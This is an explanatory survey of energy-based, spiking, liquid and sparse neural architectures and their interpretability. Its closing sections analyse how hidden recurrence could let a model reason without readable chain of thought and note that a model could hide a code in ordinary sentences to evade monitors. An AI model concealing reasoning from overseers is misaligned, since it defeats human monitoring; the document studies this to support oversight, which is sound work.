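In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield described a network of units that each hold +1 or -1. Every pair of units has a weight w_ij, which is the same in both directions, and the energy is a sum over all pairs:

E = -Σ w_ij s_i s_j

To store a pattern p, the designer sets each weight to p_i p_j. With four units and the pattern (+1, +1, -1, -1), the energy depends only on how many units differ from the pattern:

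| Units that differ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | -6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | -6 |

The network recalls the pattern by updating one unit at a time. It adds up the unit's weighted inputs, h_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j, and sets the unit to the sign of the total. If only the first unit is wrong, its total is 3, so it switches to +1 and the energy drops from 0 to -6.

No update can raise the energy. When a unit changes from s to s', the energy changes by -(s' - s) h_i, and s' always has the same sign as h_i. Since the network has a finite number of states, it must eventually stop changing. The proof requires symmetric weights and units that update one at a time. If two units joined by a weight of 1 start at +1 and -1 and update simultaneously, they swap values forever.

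Sussillo and Barak had to search by computer for the resting points of trained recurrent networks, whereas the designer of a Hopfield network chooses which patterns to store. But in the table, the exact opposite of the stored pattern also has an energy of -6, although nobody stored it, so a low energy doesn't prove that the network has recalled a stored pattern.

### Energies as odds

For two candidate answers a and b, energies translate into odds:

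odds of a over b = exp((E_b - E_a) / T)

where T is a scale called the temperature. Suppose a model that has to name the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" an energy of 1.2 and "Sydney" an energy of 2.0. At a temperature of 1, it favours Canberra by exp(0.8), or about 2.2 to 1. The two numbers don't show why. The model may have learned the fact, or it may only have seen "Canberra" near the word "capital" more often.

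Only differences between the energies of answers to the same question are meaningful. Adding 10 to the energies of two answers leaves their odds unchanged, so an answer with an energy of 1.2 on one question isn't necessarily more probable than an answer with an energy of 2.0 on another. Comparing across questions requires probabilities, and computing those requires summing exp(-E/T) over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens. An ordinary language model scores one token at a time, so it needs only 20 sums of 50,000 terms. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares this to paying a debt in instalments instead of all at once.

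*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the ordinary model's total score for a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that text. A transformer therefore already produces a number for how well a continuation fits, on the same scale for every text. An energy score makes a model easier to inspect only if it provides more than this.

### Layers that descend an energy

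One modern approach builds the energy into the layers. Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, replaced a stack of transformer layers with a single block that the model applies repeatedly, and designed the block so that each application moves down an energy with two parts. One part comes from a Hopfield network and is low when each token resembles stored memories. The other is a form of attention. For one head, it is

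E_attention = -(1/β) Σ_C log Σ_(B≠C) exp(β k_B · q_C)

where q_C is the query of token C, k_B is the key of token B and β is a constant. This energy is low when each query matches the keys of a few other tokens. Its slope with respect to a query is minus the softmax-weighted average of the keys, so moving downhill pulls the query towards the keys it already matches, much as ordinary attention would. But a token's vector also determines its own key, which adds a second term that ordinary attention lacks. Without that term, the energy might not fall.

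Hoover and colleagues prove that the energy never rises if the tokens change continuously. A computer has to update them in separate steps, 12 in their image experiments, so the proof applies only approximately, and large steps could overshoot and raise the energy.

The model was trained to fill in images with half of the patches hidden. Because the tokens stay in one space throughout, its decoder can display any token, stored memory or update as an image patch. These pictures showed that attention contributes most early on, when it carries rough structure from visible patches to hidden ones, and that the memories sharpen the result later. This makes the model easier to inspect, since people can watch an answer form and see which part of the energy is responsible. However, people can't tell from the pictures why particular memories combine to produce a dog's ear. The evidence also comes from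 looking at examples, and the study includes no language experiments.

*NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to text. A language model must not use later tokens to predict earlier ones, so each token has its own energy, which depends only on itself and the tokens before it. This weakens the guarantee, because a token's energy can rise when an earlier token moves, even if the token itself doesn't. For example, suppose the second token's energy is (x_2 - x_1)² and both values are 0. If the first token moves to 1, the second token's energy rises from 0 to 1.

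The proof therefore covers a token only once all earlier tokens have settled. It also requires the matrix that sets the direction and size of each step to be a positive multiple of the scaling used in the model's normalisation step. In a 30-step test on nested arithmetic, models that met this condition ended at a lower energy than they started with, though the energy of individual tokens rose and fell along the way. If a model learns the matrix without this restriction, its energy doesn't have to fall at all, and Dehmamy and colleagues found that lowering the energy doesn't necessarily give the best performance.

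Someone inspecting NRGPT can plot each token's energy and split it into an attention part and a feedforward (MLP) part. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) uses these energies to predict how hard people find a text to read. This can show what the energy correlates with, but not what the features behind it mean. *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) describes ordinary attention in energy terms too, so having an energy formula doesn't by itself set these models apart.

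Dehmamy and colleagues also suggest adding a term to the energy that pushes the model away from undesirable outputs. They expect this to resist prompt injection better than current methods do, but they haven't tested it, and someone would first have to express "undesirable" as a formula.

### Answers refined against an energy

The other approach uses a transformer to compute the energy and leaves its layers largely unchanged. In the Energy-Based Transformer of Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, the network receives the text so far and a candidate for the next token, and outputs one number. The candidate starts as random noise. The model computes how the energy would change with each part of the candidate, and moves the candidate downhill:

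ŷ_new = ŷ - α ∇E(x, ŷ)

where x is the text and ŷ is the candidate, in this case a set of probabilities over the vocabulary. After a few steps, the probabilities should favour a plausible next token. The model can also refine several candidates from different starting points and keep the one with the lowest energy.

An energy-based model gives an inspector a score for each candidate answer, a record of how quickly the answer settled, and a series of intermediate guesses that people can read. Gladstone and colleagues argue that the score works as a built-in check on the answer. They train the model to reach the right answer in a few steps, which tends to create an energy valley around that answer. But no theorem guarantees that each step lowers the energy, since the steps are large and some versions add random noise. The models were mostly trained with two or three steps, so there are few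 intermediate guesses to inspect.

*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives the strongest evidence for the built-in check. The researchers trained models of 1.8 to 7 million parameters on puzzles. These models refine a hidden state and then decode it into an answer, so their reasoning isn't in words. On hard Sudoku puzzles, a single attempt was fully correct 99.4% of the time, and keeping the lowest-energy result of five attempts raised this to 99.9%, close to the score of an oracle that always picked a correct attempt if there was one. When the researchers replaced energy descent with a directly learned update in an otherwise similar model, single-attempt accuracy fell from 99.0% to 60.1%.

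But the model can still settle in a false minimum, like the unstored pattern in Hopfield's network. Chen and colleagues therefore added a training penalty that uses the known solutions to teach the model to settle on correct answers and keep moving when its answer is wrong. Without this penalty, accuracy fell to 45.3%. The check was therefore reliable partly because the model was trained on puzzles with known solutions, which most questions put to a language model don't have.

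### How far to trust the score on text

The check is less reliable in language. With little training data, choosing among ten candidates sometimes gave worse predictions than choosing among two. Gladstone and colleagues think the larger search was finding bad candidates with low energy. The problem shrank with more data. On a bracket-matching test, the benefit of choosing among five candidates grew from 4–8% to 10–14% during training, but their other benchmarks did not show the same trend.

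Gladstone and colleagues also plotted the energy of each token in example sentences. The energy fell quickly for easy tokens such as "the" and "but" and stayed high for "research" and "problem". The plots show which words are hard to predict, but an ordinary transformer's token probabilities already show this, as the researchers acknowledge. Energy is more informative for video, where standard models give no simple probability for the next frame. In one clip, the energy was high while the scene was empty, fell when a blue garment came into view and rose again when it left.

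A safety monitor would mainly need the score to stay reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Gladstone and colleagues report that their model "knows what it doesn't know", but they compared only two sequences, of which the unfamiliar one had higher energies. That is too few to show that the energies are calibrated. If they are, then across many cases where the energies imply odds of 2.2 to 1, the favoured answer should be right about 69% of the time, on both familiar and new kinds of text.

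Energies may also not be comparable between texts. Training changes the energy only through its slope, because only the slope moves the candidate. Adding 10 to the energy of every candidate for one text would not change the slope, the prediction or the training loss. Since the loss doesn't directly make energies comparable between texts, any pattern across texts has to be confirmed by experiment. Choosing among candidates for the same text avoids this problem.

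In NRGPT, the energy and its slope are unreliable even as signals for when to stop. Dehmamy and colleagues note that they would work if all earlier tokens were fixed. But fixing the tokens one after another would give up the parallel processing that makes transformers fast.

### Whether the energy network is easier to read

Explaining why an Energy-Based Transformer gives one answer lower energy than another requires explaining the network that computes the energy. That network is a transformer, with attention heads, MLPs and a residual stream, and nothing in its design prevents superposition. Explaining an answer may take more work, because researchers would have to explain both the energy and the slope that changed the candidate at each step. Probes and activation patching should still work on the residual stream, but with no obvious advantage over using them on an ordinary transformer.

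The Energy Transformer and NRGPT arguably have more algorithmic transparency, because their update follows from a formula with separate attention and memory terms. They also reuse the same weights at every step, as the Sokoban network does, so there are fewer distinct parts to explain. But as with Mamba, knowing the formula doesn't tell us what the learned weights mean.

No independent interpretability study of these models seems to exist. The survey by Barez and colleagues focuses on ordinary transformers, and the demonstrations described here come from the models' developers. Nobody has tested whether people can explain or predict an energy-based language model better than a transformer of the same size.

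### Training cost and scale

Energy-based language models take a lot of compute to train. A transformer with N parameters needs about 6N operations per training token, 2N to make a prediction and 4N to learn from it. An Energy-Based Transformer needs another 4N because training backpropagates through the slope of the energy. It also processes both the text and the candidate predictions, which doubles the total to 20N for each refinement step. With two steps, training takes about 6.7 times as much compute as an ordinary transformer.

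Gladstone and colleagues report that their energy-based model improved up to 35% faster than a transformer as they added training data, but only slightly faster as they added compute. A model can improve faster and still perform worse. In one comparison, the energy-based model had slightly worse perplexity on text like its training data (33.4 against 31.4) but did better on three of four other datasets. Extra refinement and selection improved its results by up to 29%, whereas the transformer can't spend more computation on a single token. Transformers normally use extra computation to write a chain of thought, but the models in this test were too small to benefit from that.

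The largest model tested had 800 million parameters. According to Rudraraju's blog post *Energy-Based Transformers*, no independent lab had published a replication ten months after the paper appeared. The models struggled when many answers were valid. When asked for a picture of a giraffe, they tended to produce a blur, probably because training had merged the low-energy regions around many acceptable pictures into one. Chen and colleagues later reduced this problem on puzzles by matching each attempt to the nearest valid solution.

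Each step of NRGPT takes only one to two times the computation of a comparable recurrent transformer, but the model predicts text less well. At about 125 million parameters, its loss on web text was 3.30, compared with 3.08 for the recurrent transformer and 2.93 for an ordinary GPT. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 27 for NRGPT and 19 for GPT. The Energy Transformer saves memory by reusing one block, but its attention needs twice the computation.

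*OpenEBFM* (Pu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best language results at larger scale, from models of 268 million to 1.03 billion parameters. The largest averaged 44.7% on 19 question-answering tasks, compared with 39.8% for a GPT of the same depth trained on the same data. The two models weren't matched on compute, and the energy model uses more per token. Pu and colleagues could only train models that fit in one GPU's memory, because current software for splitting a model across several GPUs doesn't readily support this kind of training.

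Their design also makes the energy much less useful for inspection. The energy scores a hidden vector instead of a candidate answer, so an inspector can't use it to check the answer directly. The model takes only one step to lower the energy before an ordinary output layer produces the next token, so there is no series of readable guesses to examine.

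## Spiking, liquid and other brain-inspired networks

An energy score is one number for a whole answer, while brain-inspired networks have state in much smaller parts, such as neurons that charge up and fire, cells that respond at different speeds, and synapses (connections) that strengthen with use. People have matched some of these parts to recognisable things, including mentions of a currency. But these networks also tend to be small or sparse, and either property could make a network readable even without explicit state dynamics.

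### Spiking networks

The standard spiking unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its state is a single number, the membrane potential u, which leaks away at each step and rises with the input:

u_t = λ u_(t-1) + input_t

When u reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and u returns to zero. With λ = 0.8 and a threshold of 1, a short run looks like this:

| Step | Input | Potential | Spike? |
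|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 0.48 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 0.38 | No |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.91 | No |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.33 | Yes, then back to 0 |

The inputs at steps 1 and 4 are too far apart to trigger a spike, but those at steps 4 and 5 are close enough.

Such a network gives an inspector a log of discrete events. A neuron either sent a signal at a given step or it didn't, so there are no small values whose importance is unclear. The log is incomplete, though, because silent neurons can be in different states. An input of 0.3 would make the neuron fire if it arrived just after step 4 (0.8 × 0.91 + 0.3 = 1.03), but not if it arrived just after the reset. To predict what the network will do next, the inspector also needs the potentials, which are continuous numbers.

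Spikes can also carry information in their timing. A neuron that fires three times in ten steps can do so in 120 different patterns. If the network uses a rate code, all 120 mean the same thing because only the count matters. If it uses a timing code, each pattern could have a different meaning, and a tool that only counts spikes would not distinguish them.

Most explanation methods for spiking networks estimate which parts of an input mattered. Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals*, built heat maps for image classifiers, highlighting neurons whose spikes are close together in time. According to *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (2022), the method scores each neuron at every time step from the spikes so far, then adds up the scores of all channels at each pixel. It doesn't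 use the class label, so the map for a given input is the same whichever class is being explained. It also assumes that closely spaced spikes matter most, which would be wrong for a network that encoded information in the timing of a single spike.

In *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues (2023) combined spike times with the network's weights and output probabilities to produce explanations, which they tested on artificial and real time series. The explanations improved when the method also counted absent spikes, which makes sense if absent spikes carry information too.

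These methods make up for a disadvantage of spiking networks. A spike is all or nothing, so it has no useful gradient, and many standard explanation tools need one. Nobody seems to have tried either method on a spiking language model.

### Spiking language models

According to *SpikeDecoder* (2026), SpikeGPT (2023) was the first spiking network trained directly to generate text. It has versions with 45 million and 216 million parameters. It uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with a rate code (*SpikeVox*, 2025), which is the easier kind of code to inspect. But SpikeGPT is based on the recurrent model RWKV and is only partly spiking, so an inspector would have to read RWKV's recurrent state as well as the membrane potentials. SpikeLM and SpikeLLM are also only partly spiking. They keep softmax attention and have non-spiking activations in their MLPs, according to *Adaptive Spiking Neurons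 for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026).

The largest models come from a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *SpikingBrain* (2025) presents one with 7 billion parameters and another with 76 billion, of which about 12 billion are active for any token. The developers continued training existing models, using less than 2% of the usual data, and report that the resulting models match many open transformers.

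*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) converts the transformer Qwen3-4B into a 5-billion-parameter model that keeps more than 95% of the original's average score on general benchmarks. Running the model with spikes lowers performance by a further 0.69%.

The word "spike" means something different in these large models. Pan and colleagues explain that ordinary spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training, because their update is nonlinear and their signals are all or nothing. Developers therefore simplify the neuron's dynamics, which removes most of the state dynamics that an inspector might have studied. They also round each activation to a whole number and expand that number into a series of pulses when the model runs. An activation of 5, for example, could become five pulses, or two pulses in the binary pattern 101. This can save energy on specialised chips,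 which is the main reason for building spiking networks. But the pulses are only another way to write the activation, so they don't help an inspector work out what an activation of 5 means.

SpikingBrain2.0 also divides part of its state into compartments, which might help inspection more. Three quarters of its attention layers use linear attention with this divided state, and each token updates only a few compartments. A log of these choices would show which compartments each token changed, but researchers would still have to find out what each compartment holds. The remaining attention layers keep a full key-value cache, so the model is a hybrid.

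### A car steered by 19 neurons

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy*, trained a network to keep a car in its lane. Its controller has 19 neurons and 253 synapses, in a layered wiring pattern that imitates the nervous system of a small worm. The neurons are "liquid", meaning that their speed depends on their input. For a neuron with one input, a simplified form of the rule is

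dx/dt = -(1/τ + f) x + f A

where x is the neuron's state, τ is its time constant at rest, f is the strength of the input (never negative) and A is the value towards which the input pulls the state. The effective time constant is τ / (1 + τf). If τ is 1 second, a neuron without input takes about a second to lose most of its activity, while one with an input of 4 has a time constant of only 0.2 seconds and settles at 0.8A. As in Mamba, the rate of forgetting depends on the input as well as the weights. The rule also keeps x between 0 and A once it starts there, so the state can't explode.

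"Auditable" meant that people could examine the controller neuron by neuron. With so few neurons, the researchers could plot the activity of each one along the route, compare it with the road at each point, and follow the connections to the steering command. This is much like reading every line of a short program, and it doesn't prove that the car will stay on the road.

However, the controller's 19 neurons receive only 32 numbers, which a conventional convolutional network computes from each camera image. If that network encodes a shadow as the edge of the road, an audit of the controller would show a sensible response to a wrong input. Lechner and colleagues inspected the convolutional network using heat maps of the image regions it responded to, a standard method for ordinary image networks.

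The small number of neurons and connections probably explains most of the gain in interpretability. Liquid dynamics also let an inspector calculate how quickly each cell is responding at a given moment. Researchers could test whether this matters by putting an ordinary recurrent network with 19 units and equally sparse connections behind the same image network and seeing whether people understand it less well. The original result is also weak evidence about language models, because the controller produces only one steering command, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

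### The Dragon Hatchling

The design with the boldest claim to a readable state comes from the AI company Pathway. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, present a language model, BDH for short, whose memory consists of synapse strengths. The strengths form a table σ with an entry for each pair of neurons. Leaving out fading and an adjustment for position, each token changes it by

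σ_t = σ_(t-1) + y_t x_tᵀ

where y_t is the activity of the neurons in one layer and x_t is the activity in the next. A synapse strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together, a principle known as Hebbian learning. Mathematically, this is linear attention with keys of tens of thousands of numbers instead of 128.

The other important property is sparse positive activity. Neurons can't have negative values, and only about 5% are above zero at any token. Suppose two successive layers have three neurons each, with values y = (0, 2, 0) in the first and x = (0.5, 0, 0) in the next. The token then changes only one of the nine synapses between them, adding 1 to the synapse from the first layer's second neuron to the next layer's first neuron. If all the values were non-zero, it would change all nine. With 5% of neurons active on each side, a token changes about 0.25% of the synapses,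 so an inspector has far fewer changes to explain.

BDH has a large state, so any advantage it has for inspection doesn't come from a compact memory. The 25-million-parameter version has 32,768 neurons and stores 256 numbers per neuron in each of its eight layers. That is about 67 million numbers in total, more than its parameter count. Pathway's *Why search for a brain-inspired network?* (2026) defends the large state by arguing that older recurrent networks had too little memory for their size, since a network with N units has about N² weights but only N numbers in its state.

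The model also does not store the synapse table itself. The version that runs on ordinary hardware keeps a compressed summary of 256 numbers per neuron, and many different tables would give the same summary. Kosowski and colleagues therefore calculated the table from the neurons' activity over the whole text. Monitoring a few chosen synapses is easier, because an inspector can keep a running total for each.

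### The currency synapse

Kosowski and colleagues trained a model with 49,152 neurons (about 38 million parameters) on European Parliament debates and their translations. They searched one quarter of one layer for synapses whose strength separated sentences about a concept from other sentences, and found one for currencies and one for countries. The currency synapse strengthened after both "British Pound" and "livre sterling", although the phrases share no words.

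A search like this can easily succeed by luck. That part of the model has about 150 million synapses. If each one responded at random to ten sentences about currencies and ten about something else, about 140 of them would separate the two groups perfectly. A candidate synapse therefore has to pass a test on new sentences.

Kosowski and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that mentioned no currency. When they compared every currency sentence with every politics sentence, the currency synapse was stronger for the currency sentence in about 95% of pairs, far too often to be chance. The evidence for the country synapse consists of example sentences.

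Pathway's *What emerges in trained BDH models* (2026) describes this result as proof of interpretability and says the synapse consistently stands for a single concept. The test shows only that the synapse distinguishes currency sentences from one kind of political sentence. The synapse might respond just as strongly to budgets, prices or anything else to do with money. A stricter test would run the model on a large amount of ordinary text and check everything that strengthens the synapse.

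The evidence is also only correlational. Kosowski and colleagues didn't test whether deleting the synapse made the model mistranslate currencies. The closest they came to an intervention was joining two models, one trained further on French and the other on Portuguese, by placing their neurons side by side. The combined model still translated both languages into English fairly well, but when it translated from English, it mixed French, Portuguese and Spanish in the same sentence. The neurons' functions are therefore separate enough for a crude merge to preserve some abilities, but not for an engineer to add a language cleanly.

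BDH's activity also shows when a text is predictable. When the researchers repeated a random eight-letter word, the share of active neurons in one layer fell from 4–7.5% to about 2.5%. This share is easy to monitor, but any language model's token probabilities also show when a text is predictable to the model.

### How well BDH performs, and who has checked

Kosowski and colleagues compared BDH with a GPT-2-style transformer on a translation task, using the same data and models of 25 million to 800 million parameters. A version of BDH with extra gates matched the transformer at every size, but the synapse findings come from the plain version. GPT-2's design dates from 2019, and all the models read text one byte at a time, so the comparison doesn't show how BDH would do against a current transformer in normal use.

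Pathway's later *BDH-CQ* (2026) scored 29.5% on the public version of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. It had two attempts per puzzle, at a calculated cost of $0.0007 each. The model has 150 million parameters and doesn't write out its intermediate reasoning, so a readable state would be especially useful. The developers studied what the model had learned by testing its answers on controlled puzzles.

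Outside tests have so far measured performance. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) describes a 25-million-parameter BDH that learned to write plausible Polish sentences. Its author finds the original paper's synapse probes compelling, but notes that the paper lacks a full interpretability benchmark against sparse autoencoders or circuit analysis.

The same developer published SlayerLab's *BDH vs Linear-Attention Baselines*, in which BDH had a lower loss than a GPT-style transformer, DeltaNet and Mamba-2 at three sizes. But the training runs were short, and BDH's loss rose from 2.60 to 2.74 as the model grew from 25 to 100 million parameters. Larger models normally do better, so the runs are weak evidence of how BDH scales. Neither project tested the synapses. In an online discussion of *The Dragon Hatchling*, the developers said they planned to publish the code for their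 synapse experiments, which would make an independent check much easier.

### Transformers with sparse activity

Kosowski and colleagues attribute the synapses' selectivity directly to sparse neuron activity. If they're right, a transformer with equally sparse activity should also be easier to interpret.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this in *Sparse Transformer*, using a five-layer transformer trained on short children's stories. They made each MLP very wide and let only the eight most active neurons pass on a signal at each token. To measure how well another language model could explain the neurons, they had it describe each of 100 random neurons after reading the passages that activated that neuron most strongly. The model then used each description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron, a task on which guessing would score 0.5.

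| Model | Neurons in each MLP | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense model | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Dense model with equal loss | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Dense model of equal width | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse model | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Width explains little of the gain, since the dense model with the same number of neurons scored only 0.667. The sparse model's neurons also formed small circuits. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability that the full model gave to "eat". Across 15 more prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons. One neuron in the "eat" circuit responded to hunger, and when the researchers forced it to a strongly negative value, the model's predictions shifted towards verbs such as "spin". This intervention provides causal evidence for the hunger neuron's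 role, which the currency synapse lacks.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse ones. It did so fairly accurately, but each of its neurons mixed the roles of about 150 neurons in the sparse one. So two networks can compute nearly the same function while one is readable and the other isn't, and recurrence did not cause the difference here.

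The more readable sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense one to reach the same loss. The researchers estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires an MLP about 2.3 times as wide. They haven't shown that these results hold beyond small models and simple stories, which contain few abstract ideas for a network to represent.

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers also have unusually small circuits, although they remove connections instead of limiting activity. The trinary recurrent networks that Am8ryllis proposed were meant to be sparse too. The evidence that sparsity makes these designs easier to inspect is much stronger than the evidence that explicit state does.

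### Separating sparsity from state

Researchers could separate the effects of sparsity and recurrent state by training four small language models: a dense transformer, a sparse transformer, a dense recurrent model and a sparse recurrent model. They would train all four on the same text to the same loss, with the same number of active neurons in both sparse models. They would then give each model the description test and measure the size of its circuits. If the two sparse models scored about equally well and the two dense ones about equally badly, sparsity would explain the gain. If the recurrent models did better than the transformers at the same level of sparsity, their state would explain part of the gain.

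An easier test could use the existing BDH model. The currency synapse strengthens only when two particular neurons are active together, so researchers could check whether one of those neurons separates the 100 sentences as well as the synapse does. Unlike the synapse's strength, a neuron's activity doesn't persist from one token to the next, but researchers can keep a running total of it. The same method would work on a currency neuron in a sparse transformer.

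If the running total did as well as the synapse, the synapse would be no easier to read than a sparse neuron. It might still be better for controlling the model. Changing the inspector's total doesn't affect the model, but if BDH uses the synapse to remember that a text is about money, weakening the synapse after "British Pound" should change how the model translates "pound" in the next sentence.

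## Whether hidden recurrence removes readable reasoning

A state that persists from token to token, like BDH's synapses, lets a model carry information forward without writing it down. If it also lets the model reason at length without writing, people would lose written reasoning, one of the few parts of a language model's work they can already read. The risk depends on the update rule, because some rules allow very long chains of hidden computation while others hardly add any.

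### Why long reasoning passes through words

Information never moves from a transformer's deep layers back to its shallow ones, so a result from the deepest layers can enter the start of a new pass only as a written token. Suppose one pass can perform five arithmetic steps in sequence. A problem with 50 steps, each of which needs the previous answer, then takes at least ten passes, and the model has to carry its progress between them in written tokens that a person or a monitoring model can read. If the 50 steps are independent of one another, the model may do them in parallel in one pass without writing any of them down.

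The argument therefore covers only tasks that need long sequences of steps, and some harmful acts don't need them. It also doesn't guarantee that the written words mean what they seem to, since a model could in principle learn to hide a code in ordinary sentences.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this argument into a number. They describe a model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and mark the points that people can read, which are normally the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between readable points. Because different circuits can compute the same function, they define the depth of a function f as

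depth(f) = min over circuits C of (the longest path in C)

where the circuits must be of reasonable size. Without that limit, a gigantic table of precomputed answers would make any function look shallow.

A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has nine levels of computation. The first layer multiplies and applies a ReLU, which takes two levels. The second multiplies (one level), adds four numbers in pairs (two levels) and applies a ReLU (one level). The output multiplies and adds, which takes three more. Adding in pairs keeps long sums shallow, so adding a million numbers takes only about 20 levels.

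Nobody knows the shallowest circuit for a real model, so published depths are upper limits. For Google's Gemma 3 transformers, these limits range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model, at the longest text each model accepts. Doubling the text length adds only 20 to the largest model's limit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also compare designs by how their depth grows with the number of layers L, the number of tokens T and the width D:

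transformer: L × (log T + log D)

recurrent network: (L + T) × log D

With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a million tokens, these come to about 1,000 and 12 million, ignoring constant factors. A model with a long-term memory made of vectors has no limit by this measure, because it could read from the memory, compute and write back any number of times.

The result depends heavily on which points in the model's computation count as readable, and "readable" has no precise definition. One test is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what they see at that point. Another is whether training tied the content to human language. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) makes the second test more specific. The model must have learned the meaning of its outputs at that point from human-understandable data. Developers must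 not have added new kinds of output or retrained the model to use the old ones as a code for something else, and training must not send gradients back through that point.

A hidden vector fails this standard even if researchers have learned to translate it, while written reasoning passes even if reinforcement learning has made it hard to follow. But the standard lets a developer calculate the depth before training a model. No open-weight model that reasons in words exceeds a depth of 17,000 by this measure, and past trends suggest growth of about 22% a year.

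Depth counts every step equally, however little it computes. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 12,200 levels of depth come from repeatedly rescaling small tables of 16 numbers, which uses no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure because such steps can't contain hidden dangerous reasoning.

### Linear, nonlinear and looped recurrence

The formula for recurrent networks greatly overestimates Mamba's depth because Mamba's update is linear. Suppose one token multiplies the state by 0.9 and adds 1, and the next multiplies it by 0.5 and adds 2. Together they multiply it by 0.45 and add 2.5, so the two updates combine into one of the same form. A circuit can merge the updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, until only one remains. A million tokens take about 20 rounds in each layer, similar to the 20 levels that attention needs to add up a million weighted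 values. Depth is a property of the function, so it stays the same even though software usually runs Mamba one token at a time.

Gated DeltaNet is somewhat deeper. Its updates involve matrices, and merging two updates takes eight or nine levels if the matrices are 128-by-128, compared with two for single numbers. Sheffield and colleagues class Mamba and DeltaNet as moderate increases in depth. They find Kimi K3, which uses a DeltaNet variant, somewhat concerning, but less so than a model that reached the same depth by stacking more layers.

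A nonlinear update doesn't collapse in this way. If each token replaces s with tanh(0.9 s + 1), two updates give a tanh inside a tanh, and a million tokens can add a million levels of nesting. Looping over layers multiplies the depth of those layers. The table is based on an assumed depth of 10,000 for one ordinary pass.

| Design | Approximate opaque depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in words | 10,000, however much it writes |
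| The same with linear recurrent layers | Moderately more than 10,000 |
| All layers looped four times per token | 40,000 |
| A nonlinear recurrent layer over a million tokens | More than 1 million |
| 1,000 hidden thoughts, each fed back to the first layer | 10 million |

A looped model that applies 60 layers twice is about as deep as an ordinary model that applies 120 layers once. But if the loops share one key-value cache, a late loop at one token can feed an early loop at the next, so the depth grows with the length of the text.

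Hidden recurrence may already matter for GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model whose chain of thought is less monitorable than those of earlier models. Some press reports suggest that it uses loops. OpenAI's chief scientist said that its depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's immediate predecessors may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as they were. The cause of the drop in monitorability remains unclear.

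### What a linear state can't track

Low depth limits how much a model can compute without writing out its reasoning. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) studies state tracking, in which a text describes a series of changes and the model has to report the final situation. For example, five people each hold a coin, one of the coins is different, and the people trade coins repeatedly. The model has to report who has the odd coin at the end.

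"The Illusion of State in State-Space Models" proves that Mamba and its predecessor S4 belong to the same complexity class as transformers, TC⁰, which contains problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. Unless a widely believed conjecture is false, this class excludes tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects, following chess moves written only as start and target squares, and working out the values of variables in a program. All three architectures will therefore fail at these tasks with any fixed number of layers once the sequence is long enough. In experiments, transformers, S4 and Mamba all failed to learn to track the rearrangements with a fixed number of layers, whereas a simple nonlinear recurrent network needed only one layer.

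Mamba's update multiplies each number in the state by its own factor, so it can shrink the entry for Alice's coin or Carl's coin, but it can't swap the two entries.

This weakness helps anyone who wants to read a model's reasoning, because a Mamba model that has to track a long series of trades needs written notes as much as a transformer does. A LessWrong post about *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* similarly suggests that designs with weak forward passes can be more transparent for that reason. The two designs have different weaknesses, though, since they cover different parts of TC⁰, and state-space models can follow nested structures, such as brackets within brackets, with as little memory as possible.

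### Linear updates that can track state

Developers can remove much of this weakness and keep the update linear. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) starts with the task of telling whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. A layer can do this by flipping the sign of a single number at every 1. If each 1 instead multiplies the number by a positive factor such as 0.5 and adds 1, a run of 1s gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2 until rounding makes odd and even look the same. Grazzi and colleagues proved that every linear recurrent model without negative or complex eigenvalues, including the standard DeltaNet, fails at this task on long enough strings. When they allowed negative factors in models that multiply each number separately, accuracy rose from chance to perfect on strings of up to 256 bits, after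 training on strings of up to 40.

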